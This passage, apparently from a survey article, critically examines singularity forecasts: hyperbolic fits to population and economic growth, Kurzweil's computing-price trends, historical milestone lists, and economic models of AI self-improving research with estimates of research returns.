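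Most attempts to repair the equation have also predicted poorly. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the date to about 2040 and still found no clear deviation from the formula. That version predicted 12 billion people by 2020, about 50% more than there were. In Yakovenko's version, the population approaches the singularity but avoids it and then declines. His curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well and peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion, a figure that the world had apparently passed by the end of 2026. It then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. That symmetry comes from the formula he chose, and the data up to 2023 do not require it.

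### Curves for the world economy

Economic output is a more natural quantity for a singularity than population, since it can grow without more births. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output from AD 1 to 1973 follows the square of a hyperbola almost perfectly. The square can be explained by population and technology growing together. If population grows like 1/τ, where τ is the time remaining until the singularity, and better technology makes output per person also grow like 1/τ, then total output grows like 1/τ².

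The growth rate on such a curve is 2/τ. Bellina and colleagues mention a fit that put the singularity in 2005, which implies a growth rate of about 6 percent in 1973, close to the actual rate. The curve stopped fitting well after that, as growth in the world economy slowed to around 3 percent a year, and no singularity occurred in 2005. Some people have connected the date with the financial crisis of 2008, but Bellina and colleagues consider that a coincidence.

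The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) studied population, economic output and stock-market indices in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They added oscillations to the accelerating curve, each shorter than the last by a constant factor as the critical date approaches. The growth rates of both population and the economy gave a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a gradual transition to a different kind of growth, rather than anything infinite, and thought it might already have begun.

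They also showed that population, capital and technology can together reach infinity in a finite time even when none of them would do so alone. In Yakovenko's equations, which are a simple example, the growth rate of the population is proportional to the level of knowledge, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If either one is held constant, the other grows exponentially. When both are free to grow, each raises the other's growth rate, and both reach infinity at a finite date.

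The date is much less certain than a margin of ten years suggests. Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette fitted plain power laws, without oscillations, with doomsday set to 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three describe the past about equally well, because a later date with a higher exponent gives almost the same curve over the centuries covered by the data. *End of the world in 2026?*, on the website Physics of Risk, lets visitors try different dates and exponents, and suggests 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 as another reasonable fit. Adding oscillations means adjusting more constants, which makes it easier to match the data by accident.

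*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Hanson (2000), describes the same history without a singularity. It fits three periods of exponential growth to a series of world output that goes back more than a million years. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The 6.3-year figure is for industry alone. The world economy has been growing more slowly because, in the model, it is still partly in the farming mode.

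Each growth mode was 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within the next century, but the data contain only two jumps, which are too few to establish a pattern. His forecast is also little guide to what would come later. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows by a factor of 67 million in a year, so such a mode could not last long.

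David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit such a curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains that the foundation became interested in the long-run pattern of growth when it was deciding what to fund. Researchers who fitted earlier curves treated every departure from the formula as an error in the data. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) instead models the economy itself as partly random.

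Output in Roodman's model changes through a systematic tendency that depends on the size of the economy and through random shocks that accumulate over time. A plague or a run of good inventions can therefore move the economy onto a different path for centuries. Given output at one date, the model gives a probability for each possible value at the next. Roodman chose the constants that made the actual sequence of observations, from 10,000 BC or earlier to the present, most likely. In almost all of the model's possible futures starting from 2019, output reaches infinity, and in half it does so by 2047.

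Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's prediction from the previous observation. In a perfectly calibrated model, only a fifth would fall there, which suggests that the model overstates the random swings in history. The model also failed to predict the steady growth of recent decades, the period that matters most for a forecast. If the world economy had followed a squared hyperbola that ends in 2047, it would have been growing by more than 9 percent a year in 2026, but the actual rate was about 3 percent.

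Roodman acknowledges the problem and thinks that a model with several variables might do better. He doesn't believe in infinite output either. When he lets the economy use up natural resources, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability and that steady growth is unusual. In a later version of the paper, Roodman (2026) keeps the median year of 2047 and argues that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth. This argument has some merit, since a theory of constant growth has to explain why the feedback has exactly the strength that keeps growth exponential.

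### Why the dates agree

The singularities in these fits fall in 2026, 2030, 2040, 2047 and 2052. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a paper by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, also gives about 2040. Curves fitted to lists of historical milestones, which have their own difficulties, produce similar years. There are two reasons why the dates would be close even if none of them meant anything, so their agreement does not confirm them.

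On a simple hyperbola, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate. Growth of 2 percent a year therefore puts the singularity 50 years away, and if growth stays at 2 percent for ten years, the predicted date becomes ten years later. The world economy and population both grew by a few percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so anyone who fitted a hyperbola to recent data then was bound to get a date some decades ahead. With population growth now at about 0.85 percent, the same calculation gives a date in the 2140s.

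The forecasters also share their data. Hanson took his output figures from DeLong (1998), who took his population figures from Kremer. Kremer had relied on earlier compilers, chiefly a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For much of history there were no output figures, so DeLong calculated incomes from population growth. He had noticed that faster population growth went with higher income per person between about 1850 and 1950, and he assumed that the same relation held earlier. A curve fitted to his output figures is therefore partly fitted to the same population estimates.

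The population figures are uncertain. For AD 1, Kremer's series has 170 million people, Johansen and Sornette used about 300 million, and the doomsday equation gives 95 million. In a copy of his notes at Equitable Growth, DeLong warns that agreement between estimates doesn't make them correct. Historians often start from each other's figures, and there are no censuses from the Stone Age.

### One law or several phases

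*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, questions the whole approach because the data are weak. It compares two readings of history. In the first, growth has been speeding up under a single law since the Stone Age, and the Industrial Revolution was the latest result. In the second, growth went through a few separate phases, such as the adoption of farming and later of coal and science, each with its own causes and a roughly constant rate. Over a long period, a few increasingly large jumps in the growth rate look much like a smooth hyperbola. Telling the two readings apart would require knowing whether growth sped up within the farming era, and Garfinkel argued that the figures from before about 1500 are too poor to show whether it did.

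The available estimates do not support a single law. In Kremer's series the population rises from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or by 0.12 percent a year. Over the next thousand years it grows to 265 million, or by only 0.04 percent a year, although a larger population should have grown faster. The version Jones uses has 190 million people in AD 200 and 200 million in AD 600. The doomsday equation requires growth of 28 percent over those four centuries, but the estimates show 5 percent.

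Yakovenko's results fall between the two readings. He finds some acceleration before 1700, but also a break around that year, when the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled. He attributes the break to coal and other fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000 but not before. A proportional rise doesn't prove that fuel caused the break. But if the break is real, von Foerster's equation describes only about three centuries, and its match with earlier figures was partly luck. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) likewise finds that the equation describes the first 290 years of industry well, and that the pattern ended about six decades ago.

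People who believe in a single law can reasonably reply that the overall acceleration is far too large to be a mistake in the data. Whether the world had 170 or 300 million people in AD 1, the average annual growth rate over the next 1,650 years was below 0.1 percent, and in the twentieth century it exceeded 1 percent. Roodman's model also includes random shocks that can slow growth for centuries, as in the first millennium. But a model this flexible is hard to refute with so few observations. A single law implies that fast growth is overdue, whereas a history of separate phases allows for another phase but doesn't indicate when it would begin.

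Bellina and colleagues are sceptical for a more basic reason. Their own model has a singularity only if time is continuous, and not if it moves in steps, as generations do. The model also leaves out whatever might slow growth down, so its singularity is not evidence that a slowdown is near. They call a reliable estimate of the date "almost impossible". They also looked at inventions, which should accelerate under Kremer's theory. American patents increased very quickly until about 1860 and have grown exponentially since then, without any sign of a singularity. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but this is evidence against the view that the loop was still speeding up on its own.

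### Replacing the missing births

If the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between output and population, something else might restore it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether AI could push growth in world output above 30 percent a year before 2100. World growth has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Davidson explains this apparent contradiction by arguing that for most of history people could use extra output to increase everything that produces output, including the number of workers. Since the demographic transition, extra output has bought more machines and research but not more people.

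AI systems that could do a person's work would change this. A richer economy could build more of them, and they would produce more ideas, which would make the economy richer still. This would restart Kremer's loop, with AI systems in place of additional people. The twenty years it takes to raise and educate a worker would no longer limit the growth rate, nor would the number of children people want.

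This is a serious argument, and it also answers the objection that growth has long been steady, since the theory predicts steady growth while the loop is open. But it does not make the predicted dates reliable. The fitted curves describe how quickly human beings multiplied and had ideas, and their constants depend on the length of childhood and on crop yields. Machines that do research would have different constants, so explosive growth could come long before 2047 or long after it. If AI never replaces people in most kinds of work, the loop stays open and the old curves do not apply.

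## Computing trends and lists of historical milestones

If machines take over research from people, a forecaster may learn more from how fast machines improve than from how fast populations grow. Ray Kurzweil starts from the falling price of computing, and later timelines copy his date of 2045 for the singularity. Other forecasters list the major events since the origin of life and measure how quickly the gaps between them shrink.

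### From the price of computing to 2045

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. His best evidence was a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000.

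These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows a logistic curve and levels off, but he expects engineers to switch to a new one each time. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep getting cheaper anyway.

The formula he fitted to the chart is

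C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11),

where C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2049. This is faster than exponential growth, but C is finite in every year, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a finite-time singularity.

He then estimated the computing power of a brain. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The formula reaches that number in late 2023 and 2 × 10²⁶, enough for ten billion brains, in 2049.

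Kurzweil knew that a machine would need more than hardware to think. He expected engineers to find the software by copying the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells that would scan it from inside its capillaries by about 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges mistake it for a person. He reached this date by adding his guess at how long the software would take to his date for the hardware, so it does not rest on the hardware trend alone. AI companies have since made most of their progress by training on text and images instead of brain scans.

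The date of 2045 comes from another calculation in the same book. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains together. Kurzweil considered a factor of a billion large enough to be a break in history. If he had chosen a factor of a million, his 2001 formula would have given a date seven years earlier.

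He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes him as claiming that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. That is a much stronger claim than predicting that an AI will pass a conversation test. For 2045, the same account quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

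### If the brain estimate is wrong

Nobody knows how many calculations per second it takes to match a brain. Kurzweil replied that even a large error would move the date by only a few years, because a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. The following table tests this claim by showing when $1,000 would buy enough computing to match a brain, starting from his formula's value for 2000 of about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000.

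| Calculations per second in a brain | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ (a thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate) | 2013 | 2026 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's estimate) | 2023 | 2046 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ (a thousand times his estimate) | 2033 | 2066 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of computing power moves the predicted date by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by twenty if it doubles every two years. On Kurzweil's accelerating curve, it moves the date by about nine years. The doubling time matters more, since lengthening it from one year to two delays his central date by 23 years.

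It may be better to assume that computing power doubles every two years, the doubling time in Moore's law. Kurzweil arrived at a doubling every year by reasoning that smaller circuits also run twice as fast. In the mid-2000s, chip makers largely stopped increasing circuit speeds because the chips overheated, though designers have since made up part of the loss with specialized AI chips.

Kurzweil also offered an explanation for his curve. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people pay for:

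V = aW and dW/dt = bNV,

where a and b are constants. Together these give

(1/V) dV/dt = abN,

so the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. If spending is constant, growth is exponential, and if spending rises exponentially, the growth rate does too, as in his formula.

But the explanation doesn't match actual spending on computing. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century, so spending in 2000 should have been only 3.4 times what it was in 1900. Actual spending grew far more, from the price of some tabulating machines to the sales of a giant industry. Each calculation must therefore have added much less knowledge in 2000 than in 1900, which the model does not allow for. Kurzweil described past prices well but had no tested theory of why they should keep falling as predicted.

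### Kurzweil's future after 2045

*The Singularity Is Near* divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the universe "waking up". It places the singularity in the fifth. In an earlier book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2099 people would have merged with computers and could live indefinitely. He expects machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by then.

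The German magazine Computerwoche lists Ray Kurzweil's prediction that in the twenty-second century, human and machine intelligence will fill the matter and energy around us and begin to spread throughout the universe. He thinks a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from its first machines to this stage. Since astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation doing this, he concludes that we are probably alone.

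Kurzweil does not accept Vinge's claim that we cannot see past the singularity, but he has no measured trend that extends that far. In his 2001 essay, he says that computing will not approach its physical limits this century. But if his formula held, by about 2090 $1,000 would buy more calculations per second than physics allows a one-kilogram computer to perform.

### Gaps between milestones

Kurzweil also claims that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He gets this total by applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate instead rises continuously, the total is about 15,000 years. A harder problem is that progress in general, unlike the price of a calculation, has no unit. Forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by measuring the time between major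 events.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, compiled the best-known list, which Kurzweil used in his 2005 book. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he grouped 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change each milestone brought is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so if the gaps shrink, change is accelerating by definition.

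The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of twenty events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian historian and anthropologist, later analysed both lists. Bellina and colleagues give the fitted number of milestones per year in year t as

2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

The wait for the next milestone is 1 divided by this rate, or roughly half the time left. The waits add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would happen before 2029 on one list and before 2027 on the other. Korotayev does not expect this and takes the date as a sign that the acceleration must soon end. Some writers in Big History, a field that treats everything since the Big Bang as one story, are more hopeful. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* asks whether the singularity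 could give a date, about 2045, for the field's next great threshold.

The fitted dates are less stable than their agreement suggests. When Bellina and colleagues fitted the same lists by another method, they got 2058 for Modis's and 2016 for Panov's. The 2058 date is twenty years too late, because Modis counted his milestones back from 2000 while Bellina and colleagues counted from 2020, which puts the Internet in 2015. The corrected date is 2038, give or take 18 years, and it depends heavily on the last gap in the list. Dating the Internet milestone ten years earlier would make the predicted singularity almost twenty years earlier.

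They apply their argument about time moving in steps to the milestones, which they calculate one at a time. With the dates corrected, the next two milestones fall in 2025 and 2045, the second of which is after the singularity of 2038. But each gap is 66 percent of the one before, so continuing the calculation only moves the singularity to about 2083, where the milestones still accumulate without limit.

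### Why recent events crowd together

Modis raises an objection to his own data: recent events may look crowded only because people remember more of them. Someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will have heard of Facebook or the Internet in a thousand years.

This kind of forgetting can produce the whole pattern. Suppose a writer picks three events for every tenfold step back in time, about as many as in Modis's list. The events might be 100, 215, 464 and 1,000 years ago. The gap after each event is then 54 percent of the time between that event and the present, close to the 49 and 53 percent in the fits to the real lists. The singularity falls on the day the list is written, so a historian who made such a list in 1600 would have found a singularity in that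 year.

Defenders of the method reply that independent lists agree. Kurzweil's and Modis's lists are not independent of each other, because they use the same data. Modis also says only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. Of the other three, one consisted of his own guesses, and he had to supply the dates for another. One of his sources was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

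Panov's list is better evidence, but it includes many of the same events, such as the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools, farming, writing, the fall of Rome and the Industrial Revolution. The two lists could agree because history really accelerated, or because both authors learned the same history and forgot the same things. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since life consisted of single cells for billions of years and world population has grown much faster in recent centuries than before. But neither list shows how much of it is real and how much comes from forgetting, so the date of the singularity could simply reflect when the authors lived.

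### Modis's slowdown

Modis thinks his milestones lie on a curve that has already passed its midpoint. He fitted the change per milestone with both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. The exponential is a function of milestone number rather than time. Under this fit, each gap between milestones is a little under half the previous one, which leads to a singularity in calendar time. The two fits gave very different dates for the five milestones after the Internet.

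| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit predicts a milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. The logistic fit puts the fastest change in the mid-1990s. If it is right, people born in the 1940s will have seen more change than anyone before or after them.

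The logistic curve fitted the past slightly better, but Modis calls that a weak argument and relies on the forecasts instead. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* revisits those forecasts with twenty more years of data. None of the milestones that the exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. Modis thinks the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

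These missed dates count against the exponential fit, but Modis himself decides what qualifies as a milestone. Someone who considers large language models as important as the Internet could date the next milestone to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That is thirteen years later than the exponential fit predicts and eleven years earlier than the logistic fit predicts.

Modis argues more generally that every exponential trend turns out to be the start of a logistic curve. When a process has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 percent of the ceiling the difference is 15 percent, which he considers large enough to notice, and the process can grow to only seven or eight times its size at that point. In his three examples, American oil, transistors and world population, growth began to matter to society at 7 to 13 percent of the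 ceiling. He concludes that nothing in Kurzweil's charts has more than about a fourteenfold increase left. Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that the successive small S-curves together follow a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

He is right that ceilings exist, but his own forecasts show how hard they are to locate. His curve for AIDS deaths in the United States, fitted to data up to 1988, correctly showed them levelling off by the mid-1990s, while others predicted catastrophe. In 2012, however, he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold. The newest Intel chip in his data, Poulson, had 3.1 billion, and ten years later Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion, about 26 times as many. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall at 33 percent for a time, but about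 two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024. When he fitted a curve to world population from the time of Christ onwards, it reached a ceiling of 1,750 billion people in the year 2700, but a curve fitted to the twentieth-century data alone levels off this century.

### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the idea of successive S-curves to AI itself. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fitted the total with three logistic curves added together:

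L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)),

where a₀ is the starting level, aᵢ is the number of systems that wave i eventually adds, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The midpoints came out at 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third wave, which is deep learning, would add about 1,665 systems, compared with 15 and 63 for the first two.

The number of new systems per year should therefore have peaked in 2024, at about 96, and fall to about 65 by 2030. The wave would be 97 percent complete by 2040. A second fit, to the number of AI papers posted on a preprint server between 2008 and 2023, reaches 97 percent in 2036. From these two dates, the team predicts that the wave will level off between 2035 and 2040. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough first.

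The data stop just before the supposed midpoint, where a logistic curve is hardest to tell from one that keeps rising. This makes the ceiling uncertain, as the study's own results show. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. In 2023 these three curves add up to about 770 systems, in line with the fit to the total. Their ceilings, however, add up to about 1,260, while the fit to the total, which uses almost the same data, levels off at about 1,740, nearly 40 percent higher.

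They also tried an accelerating curve with oscillations, of the type Johansen and Sornette used for population, which has a finite-time singularity. For the total number of systems, it scored 168.9 on a standard measure that penalises extra constants, almost the same as the 168.6 for the three waves (lower is better). Its percentage errors were larger, and it did worse on university systems. Still, the total alone gives little reason to prefer a curve that levels off to one that goes to infinity.

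AI systems have kept improving quickly on tests of ability since 2024. That doesn't refute the forecast, because the study counts systems and papers rather than measuring what the systems can do. For the same reason, a falling count would be poor evidence against a singularity. An intelligence explosion could begin with one system, which would add only one to the count.

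## The theory of self-improving machines and explosive growth

Whether one AI system could start an intelligence explosion depends on how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Philosophers have since looked for the weak step in his argument, and economists have expressed that step as a quantity they can try to measure.

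### Good's argument, premise by premise

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument its standard form. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

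1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than Good or Vinge. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Every premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

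For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave as intelligently as a person. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument isn't affected by some philosophers' objection that an emulation would have no real understanding or consciousness.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. This premise rests on Good's reasoning, with one step made explicit: people designed the first AI+, so a machine that designs better than people can produce one better than itself, and so on. But this reasoning doesn't establish how much better each machine will be. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine would be better than its designer, but none would be more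 than about 21 percent better than the first.

To rule this out, Chalmers must also assume what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Twenty-seven authors commented on his article in a special issue of a journal, and he was mildly disappointed that none focused on this point.

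### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the growth assumptions. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing fast enough for long enough.

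Thorstad's first objection is that claims of explosive growth start out very improbable, so their advocates need strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough. A quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad points out that world population growth also accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating.

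A defender of Chalmers can answer part of this by pointing out that his conclusion requires only that AI++ arrive within decades, not that growth become infinite. A thousandfold increase over thirty years takes steady growth of 26 percent a year, and many technologies have grown faster than that. Thorstad would say that this is still a strong assumption, and that it is unclear what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would be. Anyone who equates intelligence with computing power has to accept that machines became 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, since computing power doubled 25 times in that period.

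The second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the most easily fooled fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. His best example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because chip makers put about eighteen times as much research into each doubling at the end of that period as at the beginning.

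These figures show that each step takes more work than the last. Progress wouldn't necessarily slow down if machines did the research, though, because each step would then also add to the supply of researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements take more and more work, provided that the amount of work people and machines can do rises faster still.

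### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a given number of chips can do with it. The simplest equation for self-improvement is

dA/dt = aA^(1+g),

where a and g are constants. If g is zero, A grows exponentially. Otherwise, dividing by A^(1+g) and integrating from a starting value A₀ gives

A(t) = (A₀^(−g) − agt)^(−1/g).

When g is negative, the bracket keeps growing, and A rises as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. When g is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at

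t = 1/(agA₀^g),

and A goes to infinity. Since aA₀^g is the growth rate at the start, the wait is 1 divided by the product of g and that growth rate.

Published dates can therefore depend heavily on the value chosen for g, which nobody has measured. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumed that machines double in ability every eighteen months and that people are a hundred times more capable to begin with. The machines match people after ten years and take over their own design. If g is 1, the singularity follows 2.2 years later. Kendiukhov points out that misjudging the human lead by a factor of ten would move the date by less than five years. But if g were 0.1, the stage between matching people and the singularity would take almost 22 years.

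The equation doesn't have to be a power law either. If dA/dt = A ln A, with A starting at 2 and time in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a case where such an equation might apply, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from each other's work.

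### Returns to research effort

Economists who study innovation usually write progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour. The constant λ is the effect of having more researchers at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour grows steadily, performance ends up proportional to E^(λ/β), so each doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of performance. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r.

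As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI supplies all the labour, better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β).

In the simple equation, g is therefore λ − β, which is positive exactly when r is above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles performance. Each doubling of performance then provides more than enough research effort to achieve the next, even though the next is harder.

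Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out a case in which r is above 1. They used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software improvements. The table compares this with a case that starts at the same speed but has r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7 and β = 1).

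| Doubling | r = 1.39: length (months) | Total so far | r = 0.7: length (months) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 64.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.7 | 107.0 |

With the higher value, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at the old pace takes five weeks. The formula reaches infinity after 19 months. With the lower value, the same nine doublings take almost nine years, and every further doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before. Even with the lower value, fully automating research could bring a large one-off jump in speed by replacing a few thousand people, but the jump would then fade.

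### Estimates of r

Bloom's figures on computer chips, which Thorstad uses against the singularity, imply an r well above 1. Chip performance doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or more than 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings of performance. Ideas became much harder to find, but chips improved far faster than ideas became harder to find. Software may not behave the same way, and the research budgets behind the effort figure paid for equipment as well as people. Still, falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion.

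Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for AI software. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. They used the number of people who had published papers in a field as a proxy for research labour, so the estimate of r could be wrong in either direction if many contributors worked in neighbouring fields or the quality of the authors changed.

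The worked case also uses a strange value for λ, 1.40, which implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and the acceleration disappears. If λ is 1 but r really is 1.39, β has to be lower, and tenfold speed arrives after 23 months rather than 17. The data are not good enough to distinguish these possibilities with much confidence, so the 17-month figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

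Estimates of r may be too high or too low. They may be too high because software and computing power grew together in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. They may be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and count researchers without regard to quality, when a brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

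Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this question for software in 2025 and found, as others had, that progress does not speed up when the amount of human research stays fixed. In their account, an explosion depends on the additional feedback loop through AI labour. Past data can therefore offer only limited evidence about r, since r describes what would happen after full automation, which has not yet occurred.

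AI might also automate the easy part of the research first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but its speed there is a poor guide to what will happen once only the high ones are left.

### Chips, data and slow experiments

An AI company with a million automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If the number of researchers grew rapidly while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have less computing power.

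How serious this limit is depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question with the little data available. Their data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient software does not help in that case, because it enlarges both the experiments and the training runs they are meant to inform. The limit is much weaker if researchers can predict the behaviour of large systems from small ones. They already do so to some extent, and might get better at it.

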